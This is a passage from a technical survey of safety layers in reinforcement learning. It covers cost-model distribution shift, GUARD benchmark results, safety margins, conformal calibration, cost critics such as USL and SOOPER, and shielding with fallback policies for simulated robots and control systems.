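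### States that the training data do not cover

A cost model can be accurate throughout its training data and fail when the agent reaches states outside that data, a problem known as distribution shift. Data collected with random actions is a poor guide to the states a trained policy will reach. If a spaceship receives 100 thrusts in random directions, most of them cancel out, and its speed is typically about ten times what one thrust adds. Without damping, a policy that thrusts toward a target 100 times in a row reaches 100 times what one thrust adds, so it may move ten times as fast as the ship usually did in the data.

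*LexiSafe* (2026) analyses this mismatch for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its bound on safety violations depends on the size of the model, the amount of data and a concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often a state occurs under the new policy than in the data. If the coefficient is 50, an average error of 0.01 on the data can become 0.5 under the new policy. If the new policy reaches states that are absent from the data, no finite coefficient exists. The coefficient drops out of the bound when the new policy is the one that collected the data.

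Constrained policy optimization reduces the mismatch by keeping each new policy close to the previous one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* gives the corresponding error term, which grows with the difference between the two policies. A safety layer whose model is fixed before the agent starts training has no comparable protection, because nothing limits how far training can move the policy from the model's data.

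Subgoals make the shift larger. A low-level policy that pursues a distant target moves steadily in one direction, which rarely happens with random actions. The high-level policy also sends the agent to new places. A delivery robot may have collected all its data on level floors and then receive a subgoal at the bottom of a ramp, where the same braking command has less effect. The states the robot visits change again as the high-level policy learns to prefer other subgoals, even if the low-level policy and the building stay the same.

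Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from training their cost model further while the agent learned, but their pretrained layer already had no violations for further training to reduce. Their regions were also small, and the data-gathering episodes started at random positions all over them. A robot that crosses a large building has neither advantage. They leave testing other kinds of pretraining data that are typical of real systems to future work. Their result is therefore good evidence that one round of training can be enough for a small, well-covered task, but it only weakly supports the same conclusion for a two-level agent that keeps receiving new subgoals.

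Their data also stop at the limit, because every episode ended when the agent broke a constraint. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which trains a cost critic before the agent takes on a new task, holds that pretraining must include unsafe actions so that the critic has examples of what it has to detect. A simulator can supply these examples, but on a real machine each one requires an actual violation.

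Continued training is also limited because the safety layer decides which actions appear in the new data. If the cost model wrongly rates an action as safe, the agent executes it and the model can learn from the result, but only after at least one violation. If the model wrongly rates an action as unsafe, the layer blocks it, so the model gets no data on what would have happened and the error may persist indefinitely.

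### Missed dangers and false alarms

A missed danger leads to a violation without warning, and in a two-level agent it adds nothing to the intervention penalty. A false alarm reduces reward or wastes time. It can also cause an accident, for example if a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there while another car is close behind.

The squared error used in training penalizes an underestimate of the cost as much as an overestimate of the same size. For a lift or a surgical robot, an underestimate can be far worse. Conservative Safety Critics deliberately overestimate the cost for this reason, which causes more false alarms.

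When danger is rare, even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous, and the model detects nine of them but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the safe actions, or about 50. About 85 percent of the 59 interventions are unnecessary. With a penalty of 0.5 per intervention, the high-level policy loses about 25 points for false alarms and 4.5 for correct detections. The policy would learn to avoid the places where the model is overcautious, which may overlap little with the places that are dangerous.

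### Results for the linear layer in GUARD

The GUARD benchmark tests the linear safety layer more broadly than the four tasks of 2018 did. Zhao and colleagues combined the layer with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a learning algorithm that keeps each policy update small and does not account for costs. They trained the agent without the safety layer for the first third of training and used the data from this phase to pretrain the cost model. The target cost was zero. The next table shows results for a task in which nine simulated robots move to a series of goals among eight hazards. Costs and rewards are totals per episode at the end of training, averaged over two random seeds.

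| Robot | Cost, TRPO alone | Cost with layer | Reward, TRPO alone | Reward with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with three joints | 23.86 | 0.48 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Drone | 1.68 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 11.0 |
| Swimmer | 11.41 | 4.45 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Point | 7.46 | 3.52 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| Arm with six joints | 15.01 | 14.18 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 7.35 | 8.94 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Humanoid (two legs) | 8.23 | 10.15 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
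| Walker (two legs) | 9.81 | 12.74 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| Ant (four legs) | 7.97 | 45.98 | 59.4 | 24.1 |

The layer reduced the cost for every robot without legs, increased it for every robot with legs, and reduced the reward for all nine robots. With only two seeds, the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the ant's cost also rose in other tasks, from 10.38 to 41.23 when the hazards moved toward it and from 9.47 to 47.76 when it had to push a ball.

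The layer did better in a task called Defense, where the robot keeps moving targets out of a protected circle. It lowered the cost for all nine robots, including the ant, but it again lowered every robot's reward. Across the 45 combinations of robot and task, it reduced the cost in 30 and increased it in 15.

Zhao and colleagues blame the linear model, which they say becomes less accurate when the dynamics are highly nonlinear, as with the ant. The difference between the robots' results fits this explanation. The drone's rotors balance gravity when its action is zero, so a linear model around that point is reasonable, whereas the effect of moving a leg changes abruptly whenever the foot touches or leaves the ground. The number of controls explains less, since the ant's cost rose far more than the walker's even though the ant has eight controls and the walker has ten.

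Their main evidence is a comparison with USL, under which the ant's cost was 9.22. But besides being nonlinear, USL differs from the linear layer by using a cost critic and updating it throughout training. USL also failed to make the ant safer than TRPO alone did. A fairer test would give the layer a nonlinear model of the next cost and keep everything else the same.

The target cost of zero may also have contributed. GUARD's version of the layer starts from the cost of the previous step, and the robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard. If that cost is zero outside the hazards, the correction there becomes

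$$a^* = a - \frac{[g^\top a]^+}{g^\top g}\, g.$$

This removes the action's entire component along $g$, however small $g$ is. With a slope of only $(0.004, 0.002)$, the layer would replace $(1.0, 0.5)$ with $(0, 0)$ to avoid a predicted cost of 0.005. Slight errors in the slope could therefore disrupt a walking robot at almost any step. Dalal and colleagues avoided this by giving their layer the distances to the walls, which change gradually as the agent approaches them.

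TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty, which does not correct individual actions, did better than the linear layer on the ant in both cost (2.80) and reward (35.0). On the drone, the linear layer had the lower cost, 0.20 against 1.05.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the linear layer as a baseline, in eight environments from the Safety Gym benchmark. Its own safety layer checks candidate actions with a simulator instead of the linear model, as Malik's does for the power grid. This avoids linearisation error but requires a simulator that matches the real system.

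More recent comparisons suggest that legged robots are also difficult for nonlinear models. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested SafeDreamer, which plans with a learned model of the environment. SafeDreamer failed to learn the task at all with two four-legged robots, Ant and Doggo, while methods without a learned model succeeded.

In *CRAX* (2026), a Lagrangian method was the only baseline that met every cost limit at the two harder levels, but it earned low rewards. *CRAX* counts an agent as safe if its cost stays below 25, so an agent that passes can still miss GUARD's target of zero.

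## Margins and uncertainty estimates for an imperfect cost model

The usual repair for prediction errors is to make the layer enforce a stricter limit than the real one. If the real limit is $C$ and the margin is $m$, an action passes only if

$$\hat c(s,a) \le C - m.$$

A margin as large as the model's worst underestimate keeps the true cost within $C$. If the limit is 30 degrees and predictions can be up to 2 degrees too low, the layer would enforce a limit of 28 degrees. But designers seldom know the largest possible error, so they usually choose a margin that covers most errors and accept that a few will exceed it.

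Suppose that the errors follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and, for the last column, that they are also independent. A corrected action lies exactly on the enforced limit, so it breaks the real limit whenever the model underestimates its cost by more than the margin.

| Margin (standard deviations) | Corrected steps that break the limit | Chance of at least one violation in 100 corrections |
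|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 15.9% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

With a margin of two standard deviations, a single correction stays within the limit with probability 0.977. If errors are independent across steps, the chance that 100 corrections in a row all stay within the limit is $0.977^{100}$, or about 10 percent. Reducing the chance of any violation in those 100 steps to 5 percent requires a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations. If the error is instead the same throughout an episode, a margin of two standard deviations leads to violations in only 2.3 percent of episodes, but every corrected step in those episodes violates the limit.

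The margin needed also depends on the shape of the distribution. Under a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values for the same standard deviation, a margin of 3.3 standard deviations leaves a 38 percent chance of a violation instead of 5 percent. A designer who knows only the mean and the standard deviation would need a margin of about 44 standard deviations to guarantee a chance of at most 5 percent. Setting a trustworthy margin therefore requires knowing about rare errors, which are the hardest to observe.

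### A distribution over cost models

A single network gives one prediction without indicating how reliable it is. In their position paper *Towards Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann (2023) formulate a safety layer that uses a distribution over approximate constraint models. The distribution represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data rather than from chance events in the environment. They argue that such a layer can provide probabilistic guarantees.

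A common way to approximate such a distribution is an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starting weights. Suppose the cost limit is 1.0, and 18 of 20 networks predict a cost of 0.9 for an action while the other two predict 1.1. A layer that uses the average prediction, 0.92, accepts the action, but a layer that requires 95 percent of the networks to predict a safe cost rejects it because only 90 percent do.

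The 95 percent is a real probability of safety only if the distribution gives the right weight to models that are close to the truth. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If the data contain no ramps, all 20 networks may predict that the brakes work as well on a ramp as on a level floor, and their agreement is then no evidence of safety.

### Confidence bounds from Gaussian processes and linear models

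A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both a prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every input. The standard deviation is small near the training data and grows with distance from them. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use this to bound the error in predictions of the next state. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function $f$ satisfies

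$$|\mu(s,a) - f(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a) \quad \text{for all states and actions at once.}$$

The same kind of bound gives a cost model a margin of $\beta\sigma(s,a)$, which varies with the state and action. With $\beta = 3$ and a limit of 1.0, an action with a predicted cost of 0.85 passes if $\sigma$ is 0.02, because the upper bound is 0.91. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, the upper bound is 1.15 and the action fails.

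Safe exploration is ill-posed without any assumptions, according to As and colleagues, who state theirs openly. The noise must be Gaussian, and the agent needs at least one policy that is already safe. The function must also have a norm below a known bound $B$, roughly meaning it is no more irregular than the designer expects. Data alone cannot confirm that this bound holds, because a function can look smooth at every observed point and still jump between two of them.

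Linear models allow a similar bound. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, consider an agent that learns only whether each action was safe or unsafe, as it might from a human observer. Each action has a score $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, where the designer supplies the features $\phi$ and the data determine the weights $w$. A fixed curve converts the score into a probability of safety. With the logistic curve, a score of 4.6 means 99 percent. To be confident in that figure, the agent accepts an action only if its estimated score minus the margin is at least 4.6. The margin is

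$$\beta\,\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert_{W^{-1}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{3\sigma}{\xi}\sqrt{\log\frac{3}{\Delta}},$$

where the matrix $W$ sums up the features of past actions, $\sigma$ measures the noise in the feedback, $\xi$ is the smallest slope of the curve and $\Delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Four times as much data on similar actions halves the margin, but it starts out very wide. The slope at 99 percent is about 0.01, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is at least 300. For an action whose features have length 1, the agent would need more than 90,000 observations to shrink the margin to one unit of score. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose early in training, and add another based on how quickly the features can change.

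In tests on 100 random grid worlds, the method took no unsafe actions. However, the safety function was generated to fit the method's model, so the main assumption held by construction. An agent with a plain linear safety model took 18.3 unsafe actions on average in the same worlds, which suggests that a confidence bound gives little protection if the model has the wrong form.

### Conformal prediction

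Conformal prediction sets a margin without assuming anything about the form of the model or the distribution of its errors. The designer sets aside some data and measures how much the model underestimates the cost on each example. With 99 examples and a permitted failure rate of 5 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next example is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore exceeds the margin at most 5 percent of the time.

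Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, add a conformal margin to a one-step check with a control barrier function. An action passes only if the predicted next state satisfies the barrier condition by at least that margin.

The 5 percent is an average over all steps. If the layer corrects one step in ten and the large errors all occur in those steps, half of the corrected steps may break the limit. The designer can instead record the largest error in each complete run and calibrate on 99 runs. The margin then covers every step of a new run with 95 percent probability, so the risk no longer accumulates over 100 steps. But this method needs complete, independent runs, and at least 1,999 of them if only one run in 2,000 may fail.

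In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrated five networks for a simulated car that must overtake another vehicle without hitting oncoming traffic. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Each one estimates how safe the car would remain if a learned fallback policy took over. The filter subtracts the margin from this estimate and activates the fallback policy if the result is zero or less. The next table shows the results of 50 trials with a permitted error rate of 6 percent.

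| Controller | Margin | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 46% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Ensemble of all five | – | 4% |

The larger the margin, the more often the car crashed or left the road. Tabbara and colleagues blame excessive caution, since a large margin activates the fallback policy in states where that policy had little training. But the margin also measures how far the network overestimates safety, so networks with large margins may have worse fallback policies. When the team made the same network more cautious, violations did not fall steadily, though 50 trials are too few to show a small trend.

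The ensemble did nearly as well as its best member, despite including network 2. It follows the nominal controller if even one member classifies the next state as safe. Each margin may fail up to 6 percent of the time, so the guarantee for the five together could allow failures up to 30 percent of the time.

### Calibration after the policy changes

Tabbara and colleagues collected their calibration data with a filter that had no margin, then added the margin. They acknowledge that this may break exchangeability, because the new filter intervenes earlier and takes the car to different states. Any margin that affects behaviour has this problem.

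Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which the guarantee fails. An object must stay at a position $x \ge 0$. According to the model, a positive action moves it away from the edge at zero, but in reality it moves the object toward the edge:

$$\text{model: } \dot x = u, \qquad \text{reality: } \dot x = -(1+x)\,u.$$

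During calibration, the policy always uses the same negative action, so the object moves away from the edge and every run is safe. The new controller uses the margin $r$ from these runs and requires $u \ge r - \gamma x$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the object may approach the edge. Near the edge, this requires a positive action, which pushes the object over. The model's error there is $2r$, twice the margin.

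If the calibration action is −0.1, runs last one unit of time, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the permitted failure rate is 5 percent, $r$ is about 0.32. With these values, a controller that does nothing by default takes the object over the edge from about 35 percent of the starting positions, and a larger margin would increase that percentage.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), proposes a repair. After each policy update, the designer collects new runs, recalibrates, and adds a term to the margin for the largest effect the next update could have. Suppose a pedestrian stays within 1.2 metres of the predicted path in 95 percent of runs, and the planned change in the car's driving can shift the pedestrian by at most 0.2 metres. The next policy uses a margin of 1.4 metres.

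This requires a first margin known to be safe and a bound on how strongly the environment reacts to the agent. The second can become very loose over long runs, since an effect that grows by 10 percent per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The calibration also needs a lot of data. Its formula reduces the permitted failure rate $\alpha$ to

$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

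where $N$ is the number of runs and $\delta$ is the chance that the calibration data are misleading. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent and $\delta$ at 1 percent, $\bar\alpha$ is positive only if $N$ is at least 922. A learner that updates its policy a thousand times would need nearly a million runs for calibration alone. The 2026 paper extends the method to control barrier functions.

Other methods give weaker guarantees. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one line of work guarantees convergence to a stable calibration but not coverage after each update, and that another guarantees only a long-run average.

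The adaptive method of Zhou and colleagues belongs to the family that adjusts the margin during operation. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use the same kind of rule:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a wider margin. With their settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each failure lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01, so the two balance at one failure in five steps. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, the failure rate is guaranteed to be within 1.7 percentage points of 20 percent after 1,000 steps, but only within 17 points after 100.

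The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call "soft", holds even if the policy keeps changing, but the failures may all come in the few seconds when the car is close to an obstacle. The guarantee is also about the learned estimate of safety, which may be wrong.

### Can anyone establish that a neural cost model is reliable?

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez are right to doubt deep networks if "reliable" means that the error stays below a known bound in every state. The confidence bounds above depend on assumptions about the true function that are very hard to check, and the guarantee from conformal prediction covers only data like those used for calibration.

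Estimating how often a finished agent fails under fixed conditions is easier and does not require a reliable cost model. Tabbara and colleagues do this as the last stage of their method, running the final controller from $N$ random starting states and counting the $k$ runs with a violation. The probability of safety then follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. Their ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, which implies with 95 percent confidence that its violation rate is below about 12 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a violation, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The doubt is therefore greatest for very rare failures and for agents that are still learning. For a two-level agent, the test has to be repeated if either policy changes.

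### An energy system that improves its own constraints

Designers can also try to reduce the error. *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach on a simulated site with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, and storage for heat and electricity. Every 15 minutes the agent decides how to run them, and heat production must match demand. The designer supplies approximate constraint functions, but no complete model of the plant and no forecasts of demand, weather or prices. Neural networks then learn corrections to the two least accurate functions from operating data.

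The layer starts from *OptLayer*'s method of choosing the safe action nearest to the proposed one. If that action is too far from the proposal, a simple fallback policy takes over. The table compares the versions' results, averaged over five runs of ten simulated years. Performance is relative to a trained agent without a safety layer, and the last column gives the average heat imbalance as a share of the range of demand.

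| Agent | Performance before training | Performance after training | Heat imbalance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 35.7% | 100% | 8.1% |
| *OptLayer* | 86.1% | 103.4% | 2.3% |
| With fallback policy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 2.4% |
| With fallback policy and learned corrections | 92.2% | 104.9% | 2.5% |

Learning reduced the model's error from 3.64 to 1.14 percent for the heat pump and from 4.18 to 2.21 percent for the heat store. Yet the agent with the better model violated the heat balance slightly more than *OptLayer* did. Ceusters and colleagues explain that producing less heat saves money, so the agent pushes the system to its limit and exploits the remaining error. The benefit of the more accurate model was lower energy costs.

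The constraints are described as hard and guaranteed, but the guarantee covers only the constraints as modelled. An ordinary margin would not help, because production has to equal demand, so an error in either direction is a violation. The designer would have to permit a small imbalance and then enforce a narrower band within that tolerance.

### What caution does to performance

A margin shrinks the space in which the agent can act. A robot 60 centimetres wide has 10 centimetres to spare on each side of an 80-centimetre doorway, so a margin of more than 10 centimetres closes the route. In a two-level agent, a larger margin also triggers more interventions, so a penalty on interventions can steer the high-level policy away from the doorway well before the margin is large enough to close it.

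The next table shows the trade-off in two experiments. For the grid worlds, performance is the reward relative to an agent that ignores safety. For Huriot and colleagues' simulated car, performance is the number of goals reached in 1,000 steps, and a step counts as unsafe if the learned safety estimate is too low.

| Test | Controller | Unsafe steps | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | Ignores safety | 26.8 | 1.00 |
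| Grid worlds | Bound for the current step | 3.3 | 0.86 |
| Grid worlds | Extra margin for later steps | 0.0 | 0.76 |
| Car | No filter | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Car | Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Car | Adaptive margin, 40% failure rate | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Car | Adaptive margin, 10% failure rate | 19.9 | 0.80 |

In the grid worlds, the extra margin removed the last unsafe actions and reduced the reward by about a tenth. With the car, filtering with a fixed threshold already cut the number of goals by four fifths. The adaptive margin then made the car much safer with little further loss.

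As with false alarms, the loss can become permanent, because confidence bounds are widest where data are scarce, and the layer keeps the agent from going there to collect more. As and colleagues warn that safety filters can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration and so cannot guarantee an optimal policy. Their agent first explores using only policies that it rates as safe even under the most pessimistic plausible model, and it chooses those whose outcomes it is least certain about. The new data narrow the bounds, so the agent can rate more policies as safe before it starts to pursue reward.

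## Checks that look further than one step

A margin makes a one-step check more reliable, but the check still covers only one step. To reject an action that makes a crash unavoidable several seconds later, a safety layer needs some information about those seconds. It can learn to estimate future costs, or simulate an emergency manoeuvre before accepting each action. An engineer can also do the long-term reasoning in advance and reduce it to a condition on the next state.

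### Cost critics

A cost critic $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. This total is the cost of the present step plus the discounted total from the next state, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

$$Q_c^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_c^\pi(s',a')\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s').$$

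The agent can learn the critic from single recorded steps, without equations of motion, by moving the left side toward the right side. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a robot rolls toward a ledge and falls on the third step, for a penalty of 1. The critic first learns a value of 1 for the last action, then 0.9 for the action before it and 0.81 for the first one, so the warning spreads backward from the fall.

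The critic predicts what will happen under $\pi$, which may be much worse than the best possible future. If the policy always drives toward the ledge, stopping for one step delays the fall by only one step and lowers the estimate from 0.81 to 0.73. The critic for a reckless policy can therefore rate every action as dangerous even when the robot could easily stay safe.

A safety layer can require $Q_c(s,a) \le \tau$ at every step. Zhang and colleagues relate the threshold $\tau$ to a horizon $T$. If $\tau \le w\gamma^T$, the expected cost of each of the next $T$ steps is at most $w$. They set $\tau$ to 0.1 in all their tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, this threshold rejects any action that is certain to cause a violation within 229 steps. But because one threshold has to cover both how likely a violation is and how far away it is, it accepts an action with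 a 10 percent chance of an immediate violation, or a 27 percent chance of one 100 steps later, if no other costs follow.

### The Unrolling Safety Layer

The Unrolling Safety Layer (USL) of Zhang and colleagues uses the critic twice. During training, the policy $\pi$ minimises

$$-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa \max\big(0,\ Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - \tau\big),$$

where $Q$ estimates future reward and $\kappa$, set to 5, is the weight of the penalty. Before each action is executed, a second stage corrects whatever danger remains. It repeatedly changes the action in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

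$$a_{k+1} = a_k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial a_k}\big[Q_c(s,a_k) - \tau\big]^+.$$

The divisor $Z_k$ is the largest absolute value among the gradient's components, so no component of the action changes by more than $\eta = 0.05$ per iteration. If the policy proposes $(0.8, 0.4)$ and the gradient is $(0.6, -0.3)$, the first iteration produces $(0.75, 0.425)$. The corrections end when the predicted cost reaches the threshold, or after 20 iterations.

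This search is not guaranteed to find a safe action. The gradient may lead to a local minimum of the predicted cost, and 20 iterations can change each component of the action by at most 1. For a car whose controls range from −1 to 1, the layer could turn full throttle into coasting but not into full braking.

Zhang and colleagues compared USL with the linear one-step layer and with an algorithm that ignores safety, using five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps after training.

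| Simulated task | Safety ignored | Linear one-step layer | USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 | 0.63 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.00 |
| Drone on a circular path | 48.40 | 18.79 | 0.17 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.41 | 5.17 | 1.49 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.17 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.81 | 2.59 | 0.85 |

USL was safer than the linear layer in every task, but in the task with hazards it earned less reward (6.4 against 13.6). During training with USL, the drone still left its permitted area in 5.4 percent of steps.

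Zhang and colleagues blame the linear layer's results on both linearisation errors and looking only one step ahead, but their comparison can't separate the two. The comparison also makes USL's safety layer look responsible for an improvement that comes partly from the policy. In the speed-limit task, USL's corrections alone left 38.9 percent of steps unsafe, three times as many as the linear layer did, while its training penalty alone left 5.1 percent. The unconstrained policy ran so fast that small changes to its actions could not make it safe. In the drone task, either the corrections or the penalty alone reduced unsafe steps to below 1 percent. Looking further ahead therefore helps most when the policy's proposed actions are already close to safe ones. USL takes 2.5 milliseconds per action, compared with 0.8 for the linear layer, but it can still make 400 decisions per second.

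### A critic for a known safe policy

The critic of a reckless policy predicts high future costs because its estimates are for an agent that keeps following that policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* with SOOPER, a method that trains the critic on a cautious but inefficient prior policy instead of the one that is learning. The designer obtains the prior policy from existing data or a simulator. The critic estimates the future cost of taking the proposed action once and then following the prior policy.

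Because the agent does not know the environment exactly, the critic adds a penalty for uncertainty to every step:

$$\bar Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, \lVert \sigma(s_t,a_t) \rVert\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the learned model's uncertainty about the next state. The agent also keeps a running total $c_{<t}$ of the discounted cost so far. The proposed action passes if

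$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \bar Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $d$ is the budget for the episode. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has used 2, and $\gamma^t$ is 0.6. An action with an estimated future cost of 4 passes, because $2 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.4$. An action with an estimate of 5.5 fails, because the total would be 5.3.

Whenever an action passes, the prior policy could complete the episode within the budget on average. If the next proposal fails, the agent can still fall back on the prior policy. Until then, it can use the unused budget to explore places that the prior policy would avoid.

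Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule satisfies the constraint in every training episode. The constraint is cumulative and holds in expectation, so the theorem does not rule out a collision. It also has demanding conditions:

- The noise in the environment is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change at limited rates that the designer knows, and the dynamics also have a norm below a known bound, as in ActSafe.
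- The model's confidence intervals contain the true dynamics throughout training.
- The prior policy meets the constraint under every model that is plausible at the start.

The theorem also prescribes the weight of the uncertainty penalty:

$$\lambda = \bar C\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence intervals and $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, $\beta = 3$, noise of 0.1 and $\bar C = 1$, the weight is 8,910. If the budget is 25 and the uncertainty is the same at every step, an uncertainty of just 0.00003 uses up the whole budget without any real cost. With these values, the prior policy would be in control almost all the time until the model became extremely accurate. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues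 represent the dynamics with neural networks, and they report better safety and performance than competing methods in simulation, as well as successful tests on hardware.

With SOOPER, the designer also doesn't have to guess a penalty for each intervention. SOOPER trains the learning policy in simulated episodes that end as soon as the rule would hand control to the prior policy. The final reward in each of these episodes is a conservative estimate of the total reward the prior policy would collect from there. The penalty for an intervention is therefore the reward that the agent loses by falling back on the prior policy.

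### Simulating a fallback policy

In model predictive shielding, the designer supplies a fallback policy, such as full braking, and calls a state recoverable if that policy brings the system to a safe resting state within $N$ steps. When the learned policy proposes an action, the shield computes the next state and simulates the fallback policy from there. It accepts the action only if the next state is recoverable, and otherwise the fallback policy acts.

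An agent that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. An accepted action leads to another recoverable state by definition, and a step of the fallback policy continues a manoeuvre that the shield has already simulated to the end. The shield simulates only one trajectory per proposed action, so its computing time grows in proportion to $N$, but it may reject safe actions. For example, if a car could swerve around an obstacle but not stop in front of it, a shield whose fallback policy can only brake treats the state as unrecoverable.

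A fallback policy that ignores the task can also keep the agent from making progress. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent whose goal lies inside two thick, rotating circular walls, each with one small opening. When the agent tried to enter, the ordinary shield pushed it back out, and by the end of training the agent rarely got past the first wall.

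Their version keeps the same safety test but chooses a better replacement action. A planner searches for a sequence of $n$ steps that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i\, r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n\, Q(s_n,a_n)$$

and passes only through recoverable states. The last term is the agent's own estimate of the reward beyond the plan. The agent executes the first action and plans again at the next intervention, or uses the fallback policy if the search fails. For training, it records the rejected action with a large penalty and the executed action with its real reward.

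In eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, compared with 90 for the ordinary one. In the double-wall task where the agent controls its acceleration directly, the new shield reduced interventions from 240 to 24 and raised the return from −0.9 to 13.0. The ordinary shield often intervened more as training went on, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal and kept running into the same wall.

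Banerjee and colleagues also compared planning depths of 1, 5 and 9 steps in this task. The depth affects only the choice of recovery action, so the experiment measures progress, not safety. With one step, the agent earned much less reward and triggered many more interventions. It learned faster with nine steps than with five but reached the same final performance. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with an ideal planner of depth $n$, the reward lost in recovery shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^n$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, however, that factor falls only from 0.99 to 0.91 between one and nine steps, so the theorem does not explain why a single step did so badly. Perhaps one step is too short for the planner to find a way through the opening.

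Planning five steps ahead took 0.4 seconds per intervention, which is too slow for a robot that acts many times per second. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to help, but the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with depth. The shield also needs a perfect, deterministic model. It can handle moving walls only because its model gives their exact future positions.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents with a finite number of states and actions. The designer supplies a safety controller and the set of states in which it works. An ordinary shield intervenes only when the next action would leave this set, but this one checks every state that the current policy might reach over the next $N$ steps and intervenes as soon as it finds an unsafe one. It then makes a temporary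 copy of the agent's action values, updates the copy in simulations where the shield corrects every unsafe action, and uses the copy to choose the next action. A robot heading for a blocked passage can therefore take another route before it gets there.

The chosen action still has to pass the one-step check against the controller's set, so the value of $N$ does not affect safety here either. Jin and colleagues found that a short horizon can be enough to identify the best route in grid worlds. Their general argument that the agent finds the best route requires a complete model, an environment that does not change, and a horizon long enough that further steps would reach no new states.

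### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A control barrier function $h$, like the one for the car's braking distance, does not require a simulation of the future. If $h$ may shrink by at most a fixed fraction $\alpha$ per step, the condition is

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

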